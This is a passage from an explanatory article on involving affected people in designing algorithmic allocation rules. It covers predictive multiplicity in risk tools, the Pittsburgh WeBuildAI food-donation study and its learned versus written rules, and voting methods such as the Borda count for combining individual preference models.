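# Letting affected people help choose automated allocation rules: methods, the rules people propose, and the limits of lay judgement

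## How an allocation rule works and where it has to settle disagreements

An allocation rule is a procedure for deciding, from information about people or organisations, who receives a good, such as a kidney, a food donation or a place on a medical programme, or a burden, such as a tax audit. Many of these rules now run as software, which often includes a model, a formula that a computer has fitted to past records to predict something about a new case. Engineers, managers and officials usually settle how the rule works. Decision subjects, the people the decisions are about, tend to encounter the rule only after it has produced a result. Researchers and some public bodies have been trying to involve decision subjects in the design, along with other stakeholders (anyone with an interest in the rule, such as staff, donors and the body that runs it).

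A small invented case shows what there is to decide.

### Six applicants, three places

A clinic offers home visits to people with chronic illness. Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Elif and Farid have applied, and the clinic has three places.

The clinic first has to define whom the visits are for in terms that a model can predict. It chooses people likely to need an emergency hospital admission in the coming year. It could instead have chosen people likely to have high medical costs, which billing records already track, but selecting on predicted costs can produce racial bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found this bias in a real hospital programme for high-risk patients, whose data *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later uses. The Black patients the hospital selected were considerably sicker than the white patients it selected.

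The next step is to choose the features, the facts about each applicant that the model may use. Age, diagnoses and past admissions are easy to agree on. Missed appointments are harder, since a person may miss them because the bus does not run. An analyst then cleans the records, picks a type of model and trains it, making many smaller choices along the way. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts these choices into three types by how much the developer knows about their effects, though most real choices are a mixture. Developers make intentional choices to get a known result, such as smaller gaps in error between groups. They make conventional choices out of habit, such as using a popular type of model without checking that it suits the task. Arbitrary choices include the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws.

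The trained model scores each applicant's risk from 0 to 10, and the clinic treats this score as the applicant's need. A nurse then estimates, on the same scale, how much the visits would help. Somebody must now set the scoring weights, which determine how much each score counts towards an applicant's total.

| Applicant | Need | Benefit | Total if need counts double | Total with equal weights | Total if benefit counts double |
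|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 2 | 20 | 11 | 13 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Carla | 7 | 7 | 21 | 14 | 21 |
| Dev | 5 | 8 | 18 | 13 | 21 |
| Elif | 3 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 21 |
| Farid | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 10 |

The computer ranks the totals and gives the places to the top three. Computer scientists call this a top-k rule, where k is the number of places. With equal weights, Carla and Dev get in, and Ben and Elif tie on 12 points for the last place, so the clinic also needs a tie-break. The number of places sets the cut-off here, but in other cases somebody has to choose it. The hospital in Jain and colleagues' data, for example, automatically enrolled patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%. It flagged patients in the top 45% to their doctors, who could enrol them if there was room.

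In the last step, a refused applicant may appeal, and the clinic decides who hears the appeal and what the applicant may see. Applicants who don't know what weights were used can't argue for different ones.

### Disagreements over goals, between people and between models

The clinic takes Ana, Ben and Carla if it goes by need alone, and Carla, Dev and Elif if it goes by benefit alone. Only Carla gets a place either way, and more data about the applicants won't show which goal is right. Jain and colleagues describe the philosophical positions behind such conflicts. A prioritarian, who puts the worst-off first, starts with Ana, although the visits would do her the least good. Someone who wants the three places to do the most good leaves her out. On the claims view, need, merit or an earlier promise can give a person a claim to a place, and the clinic should satisfy claims in proportion to their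 strength.

People who accept both goals can still weigh them differently. Suppose the nurse counts need double and picks Ana, Ben and Carla, while the budget holder counts benefit double and picks Carla, Dev and Elif. Averaging their weights makes need and benefit count equally, which leaves Ben and Elif tied. Any group that wants a single rule needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines many people's rankings or weights into one result, and the choice of procedure can change who gets in.

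The remaining kind of disagreement is between models, and it can arise even when everybody wants the same thing. Suppose everyone agrees to go by need alone. The analyst trains a second model on the same records, and it is right about past patients exactly as often as the first. But it scores Carla's need at 8, Dev's at 7 and Ben's at 5, with the other scores unchanged, so the places now go to Ana, Carla and Dev. If Ana, Ben, Dev and Farid would all end up in hospital without visits, each model gives places to two of them and wastes one on Carla, who would have stayed out of hospital anyway. Whether Ben gets a place depends on which of the two equally good models the analyst happened to keep.

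Scarcity increases the number of equally good choices. Four of the six applicants would go to hospital and two would not. Of the 20 ways to pick three people, 12 include exactly two who would go to hospital (6 possible pairs from the four, times 2 choices for the third person). All 12 are equally good by the clinic's own measure. Jain and colleagues call this allocation multiplicity, and it grows fast with the number of candidates and places. With 100 candidates, half of them qualified, and 25 places of which 21 go to qualified people, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ equally good selections.

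Switching between good models reaches only some of these people. Farid would have gone to hospital, but neither model selects him. In Jain and colleagues' simulations with the hospital data, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the near-equal models, depending on how the researchers generated the models. Some people are rated as poor candidates by every model because all the models are trained on the same incomplete records.

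Ben might object that the places went to the wrong people, which is a complaint about distributive fairness, or who ends up with what. Or he might object that nobody should lose a place through an unexamined choice between two models, whoever gains by it. That is a complaint about procedural fairness, or how the decision is made. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed laypeople about this situation in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, and note that researchers had mostly treated it as a procedural problem.

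### How often equally good models disagree

The technical name for the trouble between Ben and Dev is predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define it for models that give yes-or-no predictions. Take a class of permitted models H, and let R(h) be the share of training records that a model h gets wrong. Call the model with the lowest error h₀. Then choose a small tolerance ε, for instance one percentage point, and collect every model that does nearly as well:

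S(ε) = { h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }

The prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if some model h in this set gives a different prediction from h₀ for at least one person in the records, that is, h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) for some person i with features xᵢ.

Marx and colleagues measure its severity in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model reverses the prediction of h₀. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if h₀ were replaced by a single competing model. Discrepancy cannot exceed 2R(h₀) + ε, because when two models give a person opposite answers, one of them must be wrong, so the disagreements cannot outnumber the two models' combined errors. A less accurate h₀ therefore leaves room for more disagreement.

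The best-known estimates come from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The best simple linear model that Marx and colleagues could fit to the COMPAS rearrest data was wrong about a third of the time. Among linear models whose error rates were within one percentage point of that, they found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, 72.9% of African-Americans received conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

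Meyer and colleagues give a figure of 69.4% of COMPAS test cases for decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions. They credit this figure to *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023). They also quote the 44% as a share of test cases, people the model had not seen before, although Marx and colleagues measured it on the training records.

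Ambiguity is a blunt measure because it counts a person the same way whether one model in a thousand would reverse their prediction or half of them would. Cooper and colleagues instead use self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples of the same data agree about a given person. They trained 101 random forests, models that pool many decision trees, on COMPAS. About half the test cases scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored around 0.5, meaning that the models split about evenly and the prediction was effectively random.

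In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of good models that disagree with the majority about that person. If 60 of 100 models would admit Ben and 40 would refuse him, his ratio is 0.4. They argue that the European Union's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems a reason to report such figures, because it calls for accuracy "for specific persons" as well as overall.

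Disagreement between models appears smaller in a newer study. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 similarly accurate models and ran them on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people, and two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. The models weighted the features quite differently but made largely the same mistakes, and their predictions differed mainly for people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that disagreement may have been lower because they required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a score and that error rates be similar across groups, which reduced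 the number of eligible models.

That is plausible, but their result does not overturn the older one. For each person, Marx and colleagues searched for any competing model that would reverse the prediction. Singh and Castillo counted conflicts only among the models they had found, so their figure of about 30% for Catalonia is a minimum. The search method can change the result a lot. On COMPAS, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% with their exact method but only 10% with a looser search that used 1,100 ordinary regression models. Frohnapfel and colleagues likewise found that training every model on one fixed sample misses much of the conflict that appears when the data are resampled.

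The amount of disagreement also depends on the task. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained sets of 50 networks to read medical images, varying only the random starting values in the last layer. The networks in a set disagreed on 1.2% of cases in one blood-cell experiment and on 50% in one with breast ultrasound. A clinic therefore cannot rely on a figure from someone else's data and has to train several models of its own and count the cases on which they disagree.

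### What a designer can do about it

Most developers keep one model and ignore the others. They can instead build an ensemble, which combines several models into one prediction, for example by majority vote. They can defer contested cases to a human, as Lockfisch and colleagues recommend when too few of their networks agree. They can also set a default, which gives all contested cases the same outcome, good or bad. Singh and Castillo assign each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of their models produces. Some philosophers favour another option, which is to randomise.

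Not all of these options work in every setting. A prison service can classify any number of people as low-risk, but the clinic has only three places and would need a fourth to give both Ben and Dev the benefit of the doubt.

### From being consulted to holding the deciding vote

Participatory machine learning gives people outside the technical team a say in how a learned system is designed. How much say they get varies widely. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a range from consulting stakeholders to letting them own the project. It also cites a five-step version from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body: inform, consult, involve, collaborate, empower.

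At the clinic, consultation might mean a questionnaire about need and benefit, with the managers still free to set the weights themselves. With more involvement, patients would debate with the analyst whether to include missed appointments as a feature. With a decisive vote, the clinic would commit in advance to whatever weights the patients chose. If the six voted after the scores were out, Ana would do best by voting for need and Elif by voting for benefit, so the result would reveal little beyond self-interest. The clinic would learn more by asking a wider group of patients before anyone knows their score.

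One reason to involve affected people is that they know things the records leave out, such as the state of the bus service. Consulting them may be enough to learn this. Another reason is legitimacy, since people may more readily accept a refusal under a rule they helped shape. Delgado and colleagues point out that this second motive can serve the designers more than the participants, and they distinguish it from the belief that including affected people is simply right.

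The argument for giving affected people real power rests mostly on the value choices. Measuring accuracy cannot settle whether need should count more than benefit, or which of two equally accurate models to use, so the analyst has no special authority on either question. Marx and colleagues conclude that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice. The case is stronger for the weights than for the models, though, because Ben and Dev know no better than the analyst which model is right about them. They can still reasonably have a view on what the clinic should do when its models conflict.

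Participation in practice falls well short of the argument for it. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of the authors. Most of the projects consulted stakeholders on particular settings of a system and left the main design decisions to the technical team. Researchers often wanted to involve stakeholders more but were limited by time and resources.

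## Turning one person's judgements into a rule: the food-donation study

A patient at the clinic may be certain that need should count for more than benefit but not know whether it should count one and a half times as much or three times. The computer needs an exact number, and someone who doesn't program can supply it in two ways. They can state the scoring weights directly, or they can answer pairwise comparisons, in which they see two candidates and choose which should get the good. If they answer comparisons, a computer then works out which weights would best explain their choices.

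In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried both methods on the same people. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops, caterers and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. They wanted a rule for choosing which organisation gets each donation. Procaccia (2026), a co-author, still teaches the project at Harvard as the worked example of virtual democracy, a method that learns a model of each participant's preferences and has the models vote on each new case.

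### From comparisons to weights

People who compare options don't have to state their weights as numbers, but inferring those weights requires an assumption about how they lead to answers. Lee and colleagues used the Thurstone-Mosteller model for this. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already applied it to moral choices, using 1.3 million people's answers about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash.

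The model describes each option x by its features, such as travel time and poverty rate, and gives the person a list of weights β, one per feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives β·x, the value the person usually sees in that option. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance ½:

U(x) = β·x + noise

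U stands for utility. Here it means the good that a person thinks a donation would do for society, whatever they would gain from it themselves. The person picks x over y whenever U(x) − U(y) is above zero. This difference is centred on β·x − β·y, which is the same as β·(x − y). The two noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to 1 (which is why each one is ½). The chance that a normal variable with mean m and variance 1 comes out above zero is Φ(m), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of m. So

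P(x over y) = Φ(β·(x − y))

In this invented example, a volunteer named Rosa has to choose between two pantries. The numbers in brackets are the feature values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 60 minutes, 60% or 12 weeks.

| | Travel time | Poverty rate in the area | Weeks since last donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 12 minutes (0.2) | 18% (0.3) | 3 (0.25) |
| Hilltop | 30 minutes (0.5) | 42% (0.7) | 9 (0.75) |
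| Rosa's weight | −2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Eastside's usual value to Rosa is −0.4 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.3, and Hilltop's is −1 + 1.05 + 0.75 = 0.8. The difference is 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, so she would pick Hilltop roughly 69 times in 100. The two would be tied if the drive to Hilltop were 15 minutes longer, its poverty rate 20 points lower, or its last donation six weeks more recent. Rosa's weights therefore imply rates of exchange between driving, poverty and waiting, which she has never had to state.

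If all her weights were twice as large, the difference would be 1 and she would pick Hilltop 84% of the time, but the ranking of the two pantries would stay the same. The ratios between the weights reflect her priorities, and how consistently she applies them is reflected in the weights' overall size.

Learning the weights means running this calculation backwards. Suppose Rosa picked Hilltop. Her weights in the table gave that answer a probability of 0.69. A different set, in which only travel time counts (−2, 0, 0), would have given it Φ(−0.6), or about 0.27, so the first set explains the answer better. The computer does the same for all her answers at once. If she chose xⱼ over zⱼ in question j, it looks for the β that makes this sum as large as possible:

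L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β·(xⱼ − zⱼ))

Noothigattu and colleagues point out that this function is concave, so a search can find the weights quickly without getting stuck on a lower peak.

The researchers also estimated how many questions a person needs to answer. They simulated groups of 20 voters with known weights on ten features, learned each voter's weights from simulated answers, and checked whether the learned weights gave the same group favourite among five options as the true weights. They did in 84.3% of cases with 30 answers per voter, and in 92.4% with 100. Real people may need to answer more questions, because the simulated voters followed the model exactly.

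The model also assumes that each feature counts for or against an organisation at a steady rate. Several people in Pittsburgh did not fit this assumption because they preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones. Lee and colleagues tried curved functions, decision trees and a simple neural network, fitting each on 86% of a person's answers and testing it on the rest. The curved functions matched people's views more closely but predicted their answers slightly worse, probably because a few dozen answers are too few to estimate so many extra numbers. They kept the straight-line version, which was also the easiest to explain.

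### Writing the rule down

For the explicit method, Lee and colleagues gave people printed cards listing the factors and asked them to assign points. Rosa might give 20 points for a drive under 15 minutes, 10 for a drive of 15 to 30 minutes, 15 for a poverty rate above 40%, and 10 for more than eight weeks without a donation. Hilltop then gets 35 points and Eastside 20.

Rosa can see exactly what this rule does, and she can include things a straight line can't express, such as a bonus for medium size. But scores under rules like hers tend to change in steps, so a pantry 15 minutes away scores ten points less than one 14 minutes away. She also has to choose every number herself before seeing how the numbers work together. To help, the researchers had each person try out the rule on three to five comparisons and adjust it. The session took about an hour, and two people came back for another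 half hour to make changes.

### Building the rules in Pittsburgh

Before the project, one community manager and an intern matched donations to recipients. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017), the manager said she might favour places because they were easy to reach by phone, because she liked a member of staff, or "maybe because a kid smiled at me". In 2018, 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues attribute this unplanned imbalance partly to memory, since dispatchers tended to think of the organisations they had recently sent food to.

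The 2017 interviews also supplied the features. The researchers kept eight factors that people had mentioned often and for which reliable data existed.

| Factor | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Travel time | Minutes from donor to recipient, from 0 to 60 or more |
| Recipient size | Clients per month, up to 1,000 |
| Food access | Official rating of the clients' neighbourhood: normal, low or extremely low |
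| Income | Median household income in that neighbourhood |
| Poverty rate | Share of people there below the federal poverty line |
| Last donation | Weeks since the organisation last received food, from 1 to 12, or never |
| Total donations | Number received in the past three months |
| Donation type | Common (bread, produce) or uncommon (such as meat, dairy or prepared food) |

The researchers left out addresses and the type of organisation because these can suggest the clients' race, gender or age and might have biased the answers.

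Twenty-three people took part at the start. Procaccia's lecture lists them as three employees, six donors, eight people from recipient organisations and six volunteers. None had a background in programming. In the first session, each person spent an hour on 40 to 50 randomly generated comparisons, thinking aloud. Fifteen people completed all the sessions and wrote an explicit rule in the second one. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the computer could learn their weights afresh.

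Fourteen of the 15 also answered 50 new questions, which the researchers used to test both models. In the third session, a researcher showed each person two graphs labelled Model X and Model Y. Together they went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's own answer. People found out which model they had chosen only after making their choice.

All three employees and five of the six volunteers completed the sessions, but only five of the eight recipients and two of the six donors did. The eight people who dropped out still influenced the final rule through the weights the computer learned from their first session.

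### The models people chose, and why

Ten of the 15 people chose the learned model and five chose the rule they had written. Among the 14 with results for both, the learned models matched people's answers to the new questions 83% of the time on average, and the written rules 78%. The learned model did better for ten people, worse for three and equally well for one. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 94% for one recipient to 56% for one volunteer, barely better than chance. Noothigattu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Pittsburgh project, describe the project's voter models as roughly 90% accurate, but the published results support that figure for half of the 14.

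These figures make the learned models look somewhat better than they are, because the test used the same kind of question they were trained on. For many participants, the learned model was also the newer one, so it reflected their more recent views.

Four of the five who preferred their own rule said it handled the factors better. The learned models had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as a bonus that kept rising with an organisation's size. The fifth, who worked for a recipient organisation, chose his own rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%, because he didn't trust his answers and thought a policy should start from principles instead of case-by-case decisions.

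The two methods could also bring out different views in the same person. One employee gave most weight to income and poverty when she wrote her rule. In the comparisons, which reminded her of daily operations, she put travel time first. She found the written rule appealing as an ideal but chose the learned model, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A volunteer had favoured small organisations in some comparisons and large ones in others. While writing a rule she decided that size shouldn't matter, and tried to stick to that in the next round of questions. Writing the rule felt "robotic" to her, whereas many participants said the comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind.

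A later study suggests that people's choice of a model may not show how good it is. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021), 25 shift workers each built two models, one of the work schedules they would like and one of how a manager should share out shifts fairly. For each model, they rated how important each feature was, answered about 30 comparisons, and then chose between the weights they had stated and the weights learned from their answers. For fairness, 21 of the 25 chose the learned weights, which predicted their answers 84% of the time. For schedules, 15 chose the learned weights even though these predicted only 56% of answers on average. The workers had looked mainly at whether the weights seemed right to them and less at accuracy.

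One of them, who worked in retail, at first cared most about her total hours and working the same number of days each week. The learned model ranked total hours second to last and working only on weekdays first, and she agreed with it. Lee, Nigam and colleagues see this as a worker discovering her preferences. That may be right, but people can also talk themselves into agreeing with a plausible-looking chart about themselves. In this study, as for many people in Pittsburgh, the learned model came last in the sequence, so neither study can separate the merits of comparisons from the advantage of being the most recent answer.

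### What staff and the others wanted

Everyone's model in Pittsburgh took account of both efficiency and need. Each of the four groups ranked distance among its top three factors and favoured organisations in poorer areas with less access to food. But employees gave much more weight to travel time and the last donation than to anything else, while donors, recipients and volunteers weighted all the factors about equally, except for the size of the organisation, on which people were divided.

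The employees also disagreed among themselves. Until then, each had matched donations according to their own reading of the organisation's mission. In their models, some favoured mid-sized recipients and others large ones, and they weighted poverty, income and food access differently. The study included only three employees, but their differences mattered to recipients, because a pantry's chance of receiving a donation could depend on which employee answered the phone.

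Staff had assumed that volunteers would want short drives above all. Some did, but others gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. One employee concluded that she had probably been hearing mostly from the volunteers who complained. A questionnaire might have revealed these differences with much less effort, but it would not have forced people to make trade-offs as the comparisons did.

The researchers combined the models using the Borda rule, in which each model ranks all the possible recipients and the points for each position are added up. Nearly everyone thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, participants gave staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The three employees therefore held nearly half the votes in a rule meant to correct how staff had been handing out food. Most participants were content with this, because staff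 run the operation and know the whole system. In the planned tool, a dispatcher would also make the final choice from the top twelve organisations, using a screen that showed how each group had ranked them.

### Trust in the rule and in the organisation

In interviews, all participants said that being included made the rule and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight felt more positive or sympathetic towards 412 Food Rescue, some because they had found the decisions hard to make themselves. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complex decisions ended up trusting it "wholeheartedly".

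This is weak evidence about what participation does to people in general. The 15 participants had volunteered many hours of their time, and the researchers who asked about their trust had built the system with them. The study had no comparison group of people who were only told about the rule. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a reason that wouldn't apply to a recipient who had never met them.

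Openness also made one volunteer trust the organisation less, because she saw that staff put little weight on food access, income and poverty, the factors she cared about most. She still thought the combined rule was fair, but she wondered whether other people had put as much thought into their models as she had.

### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues then ran the combined rule, with all 23 models, on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had handled between March and August 2018. Of the 380 organisations that could have received food, 277 did.

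| | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. Picking recipients at random would have brought it down to 32, but without regard to need. The participants' rule spread the food widely and favoured poorer areas. It also shortened the typical drive, although staff had feared that a fairer distribution would mean longer trips.

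Some of this advantage would probably be lost in practice. The simulation left out organisations that were closed or couldn't take the type of food on offer, but it assumed that pantries always answered the phone and drivers accepted every trip. One volunteer in the 2017 interviews was reluctant to take her son to certain parts of the city, so donations bound for those areas might have waited longer for a driver. Dispatchers would also have been free to ignore the top suggestion.

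The test also can't show that participation made the difference. Lee and colleagues compared their rule with random choice and with dispatchers working from memory, but not with a simple formula written by an analyst, such as one that favours nearby organisations that haven't had food for a while. Any rule that keeps track of past donations would have corrected the dispatchers' habit of calling the same places. The participants' contribution was to decide how far to favour poor areas over near ones. To measure the effect of that, the researchers would have needed to test a second rule with the same eight factors but someone else's weights.

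### The people who eat the food

Nobody took part as a client of a pantry or shelter, and staff spoke for the recipients. That makes some sense, because the rule ranks organisations, and staff know what their organisation can store and hand out. But when a pantry misses out on a donation, its clients go without the food.

Lee and colleagues explain that recipient organisations often have no reliable contact details for their clients, who may lack regular access to email or a phone. The researchers planned to include clients in a later version, with teaching materials and targeted recruitment.

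This is a good reason not to bring clients back for four sessions over many months, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the first one. In 2017, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo interviewed five clients at a pantry for about 15 minutes each while they waited their turn. At the pace of the Pittsburgh sessions, a client could have answered about a dozen comparisons in that time, close to the average of 14 per person in Noothigattu and colleagues' driverless-car data. They cite later work that builds better individual models from so few answers by assuming that people's weights are somewhat similar. The final rule also already included eight people who had attended only the first session.

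It is not clear that staff could stand in for clients. All five clients in 2017 thought that food should go where the need was greatest, and one suggested that people should vote on how to define need. The five staff members from recipient organisations mostly agreed at first, but three refused to rank the factors that make one organisation needier than another. "I don't know whose hunger is more important to address," one said. By 2019 the recipients' models favoured poorer areas, as everyone's did, so adding clients might have changed little, but five clients from a single pantry are too few to tell.

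Recipient staff also have an interest in the result. Lee and colleagues argue that participants could hardly rig the rule in their own favour, since the same weights apply to many donations that nobody can foresee. This argument holds for travel time, which changes with every donor. It is less convincing for size and poverty, which stay the same across donations, so a large pantry would gain every time from a higher weight on size. One person's model among 23 can't shift the outcome much, and there is no sign that anyone tried. Two of the recipients in the 2017 interviews were willing to accept a rule that would take away their advantage of being close to big grocery chains.

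### What 412 Food Rescue uses now

Lee and colleagues planned to put their system into use next. The current tool, as 412 Food Rescue describes it, is simpler. The organisation created a software platform called Food Rescue Hero in 2016, and 25 food rescue organisations in the United States and Canada now use it, according to Food Rescue Hero's *A Milestone and a Movement* (2026). Its Suggested Nonprofits feature, which Food Rescue Hero counts among the platform's main updates of 2024, gives dispatchers a ranked list of organisations to call.

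Food Rescue Hero explains that the ranking software first removes sites that are closed or can't accept the food. It then moves the remaining sites up the list if they are close to the donor or haven't received anything for a while. The dispatcher decides whom to call. Logan Laizure, 412 Food Rescue's lead dispatch coordinator, says the ranking has helped staff send food to newer and underserved organisations.

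Food Rescue Hero credits Min Kyung Lee, who led the 2019 study, and another researcher, Jonathan Lynn, with helping to identify the factors. It doesn't mention individual models, votes or weights from stakeholders, so there is no public evidence that the tool was derived from the rule the 23 participants built. The two factors it names for ranking, distance and time since the last donation, are close to the two that employees weighted most heavily in 2019. It doesn't name poverty, income or food access, to which the other groups gave about equal weight.

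The organisation has considered adding figures on food insecurity by postal area. It held back because such data don't exist everywhere its partners work, so the tool would have served some partners better than others. The outlook for national figures has since worsened, because the US Department of Agriculture ended its annual report on hunger in 2025.

*RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way 412 Food Rescue uses what its volunteers know. The tool uses a language model to sort volunteers' comments, update their directions and suggest which donors and recipients staff should follow up with. Volunteers can report problems through the tool, but it gives them no say in the ranking.

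Ridge, who directs work with partner organisations at Food Rescue Hero, reports that deliveries have doubled at the quarter of sites that had the fewest before Suggested Nonprofits was introduced. She gives no figures for the other sites. Some increase was likely anyway, because donation volumes were growing and organisations that have an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year.

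## Combining many people's rules into one

The Pittsburgh researchers had 23 models, each representing what one person wanted. Because each donation can go to only one organisation, they needed a way to combine the models into one ranking. The choice of method matters most when people disagree.

A designer can combine people's rules in three ways. The first is to fit a single model to everyone's pooled answers, without modelling each person separately. The second, called virtual democracy, is to keep a model of each person and count the models' predictions as votes on every new case. The third is to merge the individual scoring weights into one fixed set and use it for all later cases.

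### Pooling answers, counting votes or merging weights

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, describes an earlier project that pooled answers. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. The researchers asked 289 people online to choose between fictional patients, and used all the answers together to give each type of patient a score p. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which they used, the chance that a respondent picks patient i over patient j is

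P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Two of the patient types scored 1.000 and 0.103, so the model predicts that about 91% of answers will favour the first and 9% the second. But when the exchange software has to choose between them and the number of transplants is equal either way, it always picks the first, so the 9% of answers favouring the second don't change the outcome.

Freedman proposes estimating how weights vary across the population and drawing a new set at random whenever a patient and donor join the exchange. In simulations, this gave kidneys to patients who ranked higher under the drawn weights, without reducing the number of transplants. The test favours the method, though, because it scores each match with the same drawn weights the software used to make it.

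Virtual democracy keeps people's differing models separate until a decision is due. In Pittsburgh, running all the models and combining their rankings took about five seconds per donation. A driverless car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues instead merged everyone's weights by taking a plain average, as Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*.

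Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, compared pooling with voting on the same driverless-car data. For pooling, they trained a single model on equal numbers of answers from every country. For voting, they trained one model per country and combined the models' preferences using rules that give each group of voters its share of decisions over time. Where countries disagreed, voting satisfied them much more equally than pooling did. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from keeping separate models and how much from the voting rules.

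### The Borda count and mistakes in the models

The Pittsburgh system used the Borda count. With m options, each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The option with the most points wins.

Suppose 200 people rank three pantries. Of these, 110 put Eastside first, Hilltop second and Riverside third. The other 90 put Hilltop first, Riverside second and Eastside third.

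| | Points from each of the 110 | Points from each of the 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 2 | 0 | 220 |
| Hilltop | 1 | 2 | 290 |
| Riverside | 0 | 1 | 90 |

Hilltop wins because everyone ranks it first or second, although a majority of 110 to 90 would rather send the food to Eastside. Many other voting rules would put Eastside first, because they follow the majority on each pair of options whenever the results form a consistent order.

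In virtual democracy, a computer predicts people's rankings, and some predictions are wrong. Suppose the computer swaps the top two choices of one person in ten and makes no other mistakes. Then 11 of Eastside's supporters appear to prefer Hilltop, and Eastside loses to it by 99 votes to 101. The majority rules now choose Hilltop, although most people prefer Eastside. The Borda totals change to 209, 292 and 99, but their order stays the same.

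The mistakes hurt Eastside because its supporters rank Hilltop right behind it, so a small slip reverses their vote. Its opponents rank it two places below Hilltop, so a small slip doesn't change theirs. Kahng and colleagues use an electorate like this to prove that majority-based rules are fragile. At any level of random error, a large enough electorate can have opinions for which mistakes will almost certainly reverse a sizeable majority.

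They prove the opposite for the Borda count. They describe errors with the Mallows model, in which each pair of options that a predicted ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely by a constant factor. If two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors reverse them is at most εⁿ, where n is the number of voters and ε is a number below 1, so it shrinks exponentially as voters are added. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, heavy noise often reversed options with nearly tied scores but rarely those with well-separated scores.

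The theorem assumes that the models are equally accurate and err independently. In Pittsburgh there were only 23 models, and their accuracy varied widely. A straight-line model also makes the same error for everyone who prefers medium-sized organisations, so adding more such people would not cancel it out.

Lee and colleagues report that participants mostly liked the Borda count. Five appreciated that it gave every organisation a score, although three found it hard to think of an alternative. The method favoured compromises, so the twelve organisations on the dispatcher's screen often included no group's first choice. Seven participants asked to see the groups' first choices as well.

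The Borda count tolerates mistakes, but it doesn't protect minorities. If 60% of voters rank the options one way and 40% rank them in reverse order, the result is the majority's full ranking.

### How averaging shrinks a minority

Averaging people's weights seems like a fairer compromise, since everyone's numbers go into the result. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) tested this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* on the simplest case, in which there is a majority and a minority and the members of each group all agree with one another.

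Only the ratios between a person's weights affect their ranking, so with two features we can draw each person's weights as an arrow and describe it by its angle. Suppose the features are a pantry's size and the time since its last donation. Sixty percent of people favor larger pantries and ignore waiting time, so their arrow points along the size axis, at 0 degrees. The other 40% favor smaller pantries and give waiting time a little weight (−0.98 for size and 0.17 for waiting time), which puts their arrow at 170 degrees.

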